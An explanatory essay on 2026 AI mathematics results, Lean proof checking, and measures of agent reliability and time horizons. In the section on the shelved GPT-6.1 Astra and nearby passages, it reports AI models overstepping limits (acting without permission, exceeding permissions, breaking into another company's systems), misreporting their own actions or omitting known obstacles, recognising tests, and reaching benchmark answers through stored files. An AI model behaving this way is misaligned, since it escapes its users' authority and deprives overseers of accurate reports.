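Some untrained people can win the ARC-AGI-3 games. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies also announced solutions to problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve. Outsiders have confirmed a few of these solutions very thoroughly, but for many others the main evidence is still the company's own statement.

The steepest measured rise in scores was on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Each problem's author already knows the answer, which makes the test easy to mark.

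Epoch also has a set of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of short questions, many of them still open. AI solved two (3%) within Epoch's fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. It does much worse on these problems than on those with known answers, where its marks are nearly perfect.

### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

Mathematicians didn't know whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always have physically meaningful solutions (Freiberger, 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*). The alternative is a singularity, where a tiny part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast (Quanta Magazine). The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

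On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had found a singularity. Twelve hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced solutions to several closely related problems, which he had worked on with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes OpenAI's result as a solution to a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

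Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Buckmaster published three results with finished Lean checks and held back a fourth because its check was still running. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

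Mathematicians have still not accepted OpenAI's result as fully as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, a UA.News article relaying a BBC report of 2 December, says OpenAI's result has not been verified with the same confidence.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In November Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said that confirming them could take some time. Nobody has published a count of confirmed theorems.

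### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which divide only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 and about 7.8% of those up to one million. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found a link between such errors and the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

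Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum gives a finite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

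Earlier in 2026, hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis. "The basic status is: nothing is happening," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the magazine that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. He said he had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and that the method also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis. Anthropic made no announcement and, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, declined to comment. The company's shares had begun trading the day before the note appeared, so it had an obvious interest in good news. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied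 any cynical motive.

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. Within hours, mathematicians around the world were running the code. His note also mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many outlets repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said this was a joke.

### What a Lean check guarantees

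Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a theorem only if each step follows from basic axioms or from something it has already accepted. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude or read 17 million lines to accept the conclusion.

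A successful check can still mislead people in three ways:

- The theorem in the file may differ from the famous problem, for example because of a faulty definition.
- The code may assume something it should have proved.
- The kernel may have a bug.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

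Sutherland ran his own checks and published a log. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two separate checkers also accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about three. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others too. Inc. Russia reports that Sutherland had finished by 27 November and that all the main checks had succeeded.

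Despite its name, the generalised result covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. It does not settle the question for wider families of L-functions.

*Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, December 2026) said that none of the year's AI proofs had "actually been verified". This is wrong for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unless "verified" means that mathematicians have read and understood the argument. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, said that nobody yet fully understands it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quoted Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who complained that mathematics asks "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

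The proof has since become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day. He is also writing an explanation for mathematicians, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete.

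The Clay Institute has not awarded the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and added, "We haven't decided," as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* says the institute later moved the problem to a list of "active" problems, but this machine-written summary credits the proof to the wrong mathematician and may have other errors.

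### How a 1% success rate can solve a problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. With p = 0.01 and k = 500, it is about 99%. A laboratory with a dependable checker can run all 500 attempts, discard the failures and publish a correct answer. A user without a checker could also collect 500 answers, but about 495 would be wrong and the user couldn't tell which five were right. In practice that user asks once and has a 1% chance of getting a right answer.

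Exceptional results can coexist with weak reliability because the same model can produce a historic proof for a laboratory and be nearly useless to a user.

Checking parts of a proof separately helps even more. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate results, and the model gets each one right in one attempt out of ten. It would get the whole proof right once in ten billion attempts. If a checker can confirm each result before the model moves on to the next, the model needs about ten attempts at each, or 100 in all.

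The checker has to be very accurate because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Out of 10,000 attempts at p = 0.01, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, about nine out of ten accepted answers will be wrong.

More attempts don't always help. A model might have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate would be 1%, but even with 500 attempts at each problem it would solve only half the set. If its success rate on a problem were one in a million, 500 attempts would give it only a 0.05% chance of solving it. A verified proof is therefore evidence of real ability, because a checker can only pick out a good answer that the model has produced.

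Anthropic described one search of this kind in August. Someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found another new result about the zeta function. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the result, and Anthropic says a Lean version passed a standard validation tool. No comparable count of failed attempts is available for the November proof. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing to solve such problems.

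### Where good checks exist

Formal proof has the best checker of any difficult field, since checks on other work are partial or too slow to run hundreds of times.

| Task | Available check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | A kernel checks every step in minutes or hours | Whether the theorem is the intended one, and whether anyone can learn from the proof |
| Factoring a large number | Multiply the factors together | Almost nothing |
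| Writing software | Run the tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Writing a legal brief | Look up the cases it cites | Whether the argument will persuade a judge |
| Proposing a new enzyme or drug | Laboratory experiments | Often whether it works outside the laboratory |
| Sending a payment or an important email | Someone reads it first | What the recipient will do, which nobody can undo afterwards |

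In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately claimed to have settled VP versus VNP, a question in theoretical computer science about which algebraic calculations are unavoidably slow. OpenAI also claimed to have found the exact limit on how efficiently computers can multiply large grids of numbers. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that these results came with formal checks but may take years to understand fully.

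Results in physics are less settled. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, and Inc. Russia describes his 83-page paper as still under discussion. A computer can check the algebra, but only experiments can show whether gravity behaves as the paper describes, and AI can't speed up every experiment. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly predicts that the fields most dependent on deduction will change first.

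Expert review can work where there is no automatic check. On 30 November Anthropic published Claude's theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, leading cryptographers from several universities reviewed the findings, which pose no practical threat to today's systems. But experts can't review 500 candidate papers to find the good one.

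### What the people contributed

Alpöge's account is the main evidence about who did what. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, reproduces long extracts from it. He says that he chose the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The approach builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Calculus shows whether a zero repeats, but this doesn't work for whole numbers.

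The replacement was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X links, or 1,000 links for a sum up to one million. Alpöge admits he has not mastered the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

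Alpöge had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, had wanted to solve the problem since he was young, and had a version of Claude that the public can't use. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in an interview excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The August result is better evidence of what Claude can do without expert direction, because the staff running it did little more than encourage it to keep going. They still chose the problem, however, and specialists examined the result.

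People were less involved in shortening the proof. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for Sernau's versions, while he and his colleagues gave direction and advice, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau said that some parts needed completely new arguments.

The mathematician Alessandro Masullo may have come close to the same result without AI. On the same day as Alpöge, he released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If he can complete it, at least one person could match the result, though Alpöge and Claude needed only about six weeks.

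### Who deserves the credit

Both groups working on Navier–Stokes relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. Globes reports that some of the scepticism about OpenAI's announcement came from complaints that the company had depended on other researchers more than it acknowledged. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the 2023 *Sparks* paper and now works at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

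On 23 September Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed little beyond what the researchers told it, even if the system is real. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but only a record of the group's exchanges with Claude could show who discovered them. Until someone publishes that record, the discovery is weak evidence that Claude can do original science.

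Lean can't settle disputes over who had the main idea first, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

### Solving problems and building theory

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and create concepts that others use for decades. Nearly all the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed. The model behind the August result, however, pursued a finding nobody had asked for. Sutherland called that result evidence that AI can do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems".

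The November proof is a mixed case. An analysis of the original code found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it. The rest built tools, many of them from established theories that Mathlib lacked. Translating known theory into Lean is useful, but it isn't inventing theory. The chain of theta lifts may be a new method that others can apply elsewhere, though mathematicians will have to understand it first. thezvi mentions a later OpenAI paper that might count as theory-building, but there is a dispute about earlier work it should have cited. If its main ideas were already in the literature, the paper wouldn't be an example of theory-building.

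### General reasoning or a narrow strength?

In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because solving it should require a new kind of mathematics or a link between distant areas. If he was right, a model that contributed crucial steps did more than repeat familiar patterns, which supports the view that these results show general reasoning. Bridson told the BBC that nobody should underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability any longer. He compared mathematics to a canary in a coal mine, an early sign of changes that will reach the rest of science.

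Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes a great deal but leaves out much of ordinary life. *Understanding AI* suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The newsletter *thezvi* describes the mathematics as deeply impressive but calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

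Most of the great successes are in fields where results can be checked, a pattern that fits either of these readings. A model equally good at mathematics and business strategy would still have most of its confirmed successes in mathematics, because a proof can be confirmed in a day and a strategy may take years. Training could also produce the pattern by making the model better at mathematics, since a developer can automatically reward a correct proof but not a wise strategy.

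A fairer comparison would give the same model one attempt at each of many tasks, including some that only people can judge, and have experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the model succeeded about as often on those tasks as on the others, its reasoning would be general, and the lack of a checker would explain most of the difference in results so far. Without such a comparison, the Riemann proof is very strong evidence that Claude, working with an expert, can do original mathematics, but it is little evidence of how well Claude would do at a task where nobody can check the answer.

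## Reliability as a property separate from capability

Most people who use an agent give it one attempt and, unlike a laboratory with a proof checker, have no automatic way to find its mistakes. According to Axios, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can draft a tax return from a US wage form (W-2). A taxpayer would also want to know whether Astra gets the return right every time, including when the form has a new layout. They would want to know which returns are likely to contain mistakes, and whether those mistakes could be as minor as a misspelt street name or as serious as filing a return without permission.

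In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University call these four concerns consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took the four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

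Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list three requirements for an engineering claim of reliability: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will work, and evidence. All three are hard to supply for an agent. It may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter any web page or instruction, and evidence about it can go out of date when someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and offer their measures as a working substitute until the field agrees on formal definitions.

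### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose an employer tests two agents on the same ten jobs. The first always completes the same eight and fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of completing each job on every attempt. A benchmark that reports only the average success rate would rank them equal.

Outcome consistency separates them. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a job, the score for that job is:

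C = (2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average over the jobs. For the steady agent, p is always 1 or 0, so every job scores 1. For the erratic agent, 2p − 1 is always 0.6, so every job scores 0.36. Another measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a job succeed. Over the ten jobs, pass^5 averages 0.80 for the steady agent and 0.8⁵, or 0.33, for the erratic one.

Once testing has shown which eight jobs the steady agent can do, an employer could let it do those alone and give the other two to a person. This works as long as new work resembles the jobs in the test.

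The erratic agent would get about 200 of every 1,000 jobs wrong, and any result might be one of them, so someone has to check them all. Checking is worthwhile if it takes much less time than doing the job. If the check is both quick and reliable, the erratic agent is the better of the two, because it will almost certainly succeed at any of the ten jobs within five attempts, while the steady agent always fails at two of them.

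An agent that fails at everything also scores 1 on outcome consistency, so a high score isn't always good. The score also depends on average accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that averages 50% can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that averages 80% can't score below 0.36. Agents also look more consistent when they are run only a few times. If the employer tried the erratic agent five times on each job, its expected score would be 0.49, because it would succeed all five times on about a third of the jobs and look perfectly consistent on those.

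### Costs, wording, confidence and harm

Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency by whether an agent takes the same kinds of action in the same order from run to run, which matters to anyone who has to audit its work, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. They give outcomes, actions and resources equal weight. Users don't always want consistency, though. A brainstorming tool that produced identical ideas every day would score well but be of little use.

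Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The changes are faults in the agent's tools, data in a new format, and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when a user rewords the request scores 0.75 for robustness to rewording.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each job how confident it is that it succeeded. They sort the N jobs into groups by stated confidence and compute calibration:

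P = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here n is the number of jobs in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 50 jobs and gets 35 right, then reports 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second, so the average gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.90.

Even when an agent is well calibrated, its confidence may not help a user decide which results to check. The erratic agent would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 80% confidence every time, but a user couldn't use that number to distinguish its successes from its failures. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence numbers would score about 0.5. The steady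 agent could score 1 by reporting 100% confidence on the eight jobs it can do and 0% on the rest.

The predictability score that counts toward the overall total combines both qualities. It is a Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The steady agent with perfect confidence scores 1, and the erratic agent that always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84.

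Safety, in the narrow sense Rabanser and colleagues use, is about the damage an agent does while carrying out a legitimate request:

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, such as charging the wrong amount. Each violation gets a severity score of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 20% of its tasks scores 0.95 for safety, the same as one that commits a severe breach in 5% of them. Few employers would consider these agents equally safe, so it is better to look at frequency and severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

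### Fifteen models, five runs a task

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. People typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

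Each model did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of its data. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output. Small differences still remained, for example because data-centre chips round numbers differently depending on how busy they are.

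Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 models.

| Measure | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consistency overall | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
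| Share of tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Calibration and rule-following have improved greatly. Newer models break far fewer rules, and most of the remaining breaches are of low or moderate severity, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common. Most models also handle broken tools and reformatted data well.

Consistency has improved much less. A model with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76 on overall consistency, almost the same as the most accurate model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

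Discrimination, which measures whether a model is more confident when it is right, is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The most accurate model scored 0.54, barely better than chance. On the airline tasks, nearly every model was badly overconfident, and for most of them, accepting only high-confidence answers did not raise accuracy.

Over the 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely detectable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong, whereas on GAIA an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start a completely different search.

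Whether the gain in reliability counts as small depends partly on the scale. The least accurate model already scored 0.69 for overall reliability, helped by a robustness score of 0.92, which left little room for improvement. From that model to the most accurate one, the shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the shortfall in accuracy fell by about three-quarters. Measured this way, reliability still lags accuracy, but by less than a flat line on a chart suggests.

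Outcome consistency has also improved more than the general finding implies. The four most accurate models scored between 0.81 and 0.87, and none of the other 11 scored above 0.80. Some of this difference comes from the formula, which gives accurate models a higher minimum score. But a model with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.85 is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. It might get the same result every time on 85% of tasks and succeed half the time on the rest.

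An early version of the paper made models look worse because its formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as a near-even split. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the corrected formula gives four out of five a score of 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a stored file or on public websites, and they blocked these routes.

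The final results have other limits. Each benchmark used a single harness, and OpenAI's models ran through an older interface, which may have lowered their scores, the same problem OpenAI complained about with ARC-AGI-3. Each airline task accounts for almost four percentage points. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the violations. Five runs are also too few to measure rare failures. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five, and an employer who wanted 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100 jobs would need about 300 runs without a failure.

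The study predates GPT-6 Astra. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 models, and the newest was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. The results are good evidence that capability and reliability can improve at different rates, but they can't show how reliable the models behind the September claims are.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Hallucination, the confident statement of something false, is the failure users know best. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the work of checking for them. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2025 Deloitte Australia report for the Australian government cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court.

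A model can decline to answer a question, so its error rate can be lower than 100% minus its accuracy. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while another answers 65, gets 55 right and declines the other 35. The first model has higher accuracy, 60% against 55%, but makes four times as many errors, 40 against 10.

The guesser would rank first on most tests because they count only correct answers. According to Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, OpenAI blames this kind of scoring for the persistence of hallucinations. With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. Under that rule, the guesser in the example would score 20 and the cautious model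 45.

GAIA scores an answer by comparing it with the correct one, so a model that declines to answer gets no more credit than one that invents something. A GAIA accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't mean the model hallucinated on the other 20%. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the question to a person. They count a correct answer based on invented premises as a failure, because the same reasoning may produce a wrong answer next time.

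Agents can also make false statements about their own work, which are harder for a user to catch than a wrong date. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra makes fewer unfounded claims about its own abilities than earlier models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. But OpenAI also says, in its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, that both are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on a job, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An accuracy score might not capture these omissions, because every sentence in the model's report could be true.

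### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. OpenAI gave no new release date (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*).

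Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and worse at keeping to the limits users set. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

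These changes may have a common cause. An agent must get around some obstacles to be useful, but if it tries to get around all of them, it will sometimes break a rule. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through problems.

Greater ability doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI built an internal test based on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Insider, when the models ran without their usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

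Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The tests differed, so both results can be right. They show why engineers insist on stating the operating conditions, because a perfect score on one test of obedience is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another setting.

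OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The new model's safety report describes the two as similar on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The report also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so thezvi suspects that the similar scores hide a decline in alignment.

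### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

A model that succeeded at every task would also be perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence would be justified every time. By this argument, better models will eventually make separate tests of reliability unnecessary.

Rabanser and colleagues concede the point for perfect accuracy but say that no model is close to it on realistic tasks. As models improve, researchers also write harder tests, and people give agents harder work. Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents do.

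A benchmark score of 100% doesn't guarantee robustness or safety, because it only shows success on the benchmark's own wording and conditions. τ-bench, for example, marks a task as a success if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that correctly changes a booking without verifying the caller's identity. The agent passes because the caller happens to be the right person, but an impostor could use the same gap. An agent could skip verification on every task and still have perfect accuracy.

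The objection is more plausible as a claim about trends. The four models with the highest overall reliability on the Princeton tracker are also the four most accurate, so capability does seem to bring some reliability. But the relation is loose. One model with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76 for reliability, while another with 52.8% accuracy scored 0.73. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer exception, because OpenAI found in its own tests that one part of the model's reliability had got worse as it became more capable.

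### Does general intelligence require reliability?

People forget appointments, misread forms and give different answers on different days, so it would be unreasonable to deny that a machine has general intelligence because it does the same.

The ordinary meaning of "can" includes some reliability. Sinking one 15-metre putt doesn't make someone able to sink 15-metre putts. How often a person has to succeed depends on the task. A baseball player who gets a hit in three of ten attempts is very good, while a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug once in 100 prescriptions is dangerous. A sensible requirement for a machine is therefore the success rate of competent people at the same task, which may be far below 100%. A system that succeeds once in 500 attempts at something people do nearly every time would not meet it.

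Human mistakes are also easier to manage. People often ask for help when they are unsure, and different people tend to make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, and then the second review adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates gave a misleading estimate of how often that would happen.

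Rabanser and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether the models are less consistent than human workers. A customer-service clerk who saw the same refund request in five different wordings might also decide it inconsistently.

How much reliability AGI requires depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter's formula uses an agent's expected reward, so if every job had the same weight, the steady and erratic agents would get the same score. Legg's minimal AGI is stricter because it requires an agent to do what people can typically do, and people typically get everyday tasks right. OpenAI's charter requires still more reliability, because nobody checks each of a "highly autonomous" system's results before it takes effect. An agent that gets 90% of its work right and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant to someone who reads everything it produces, but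 to meet the charter's definition it would also have to outperform a human employee without that review.

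## Long tasks and how errors add up

An agent that works for a day without review has many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can ruin the whole job. METR measures how well agents handle long tasks by estimating their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The horizon for near-certain success is much shorter, probably minutes.

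### How METR estimates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
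2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The formula for the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the agent succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

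A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

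METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single long task, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From 3.5 minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
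| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
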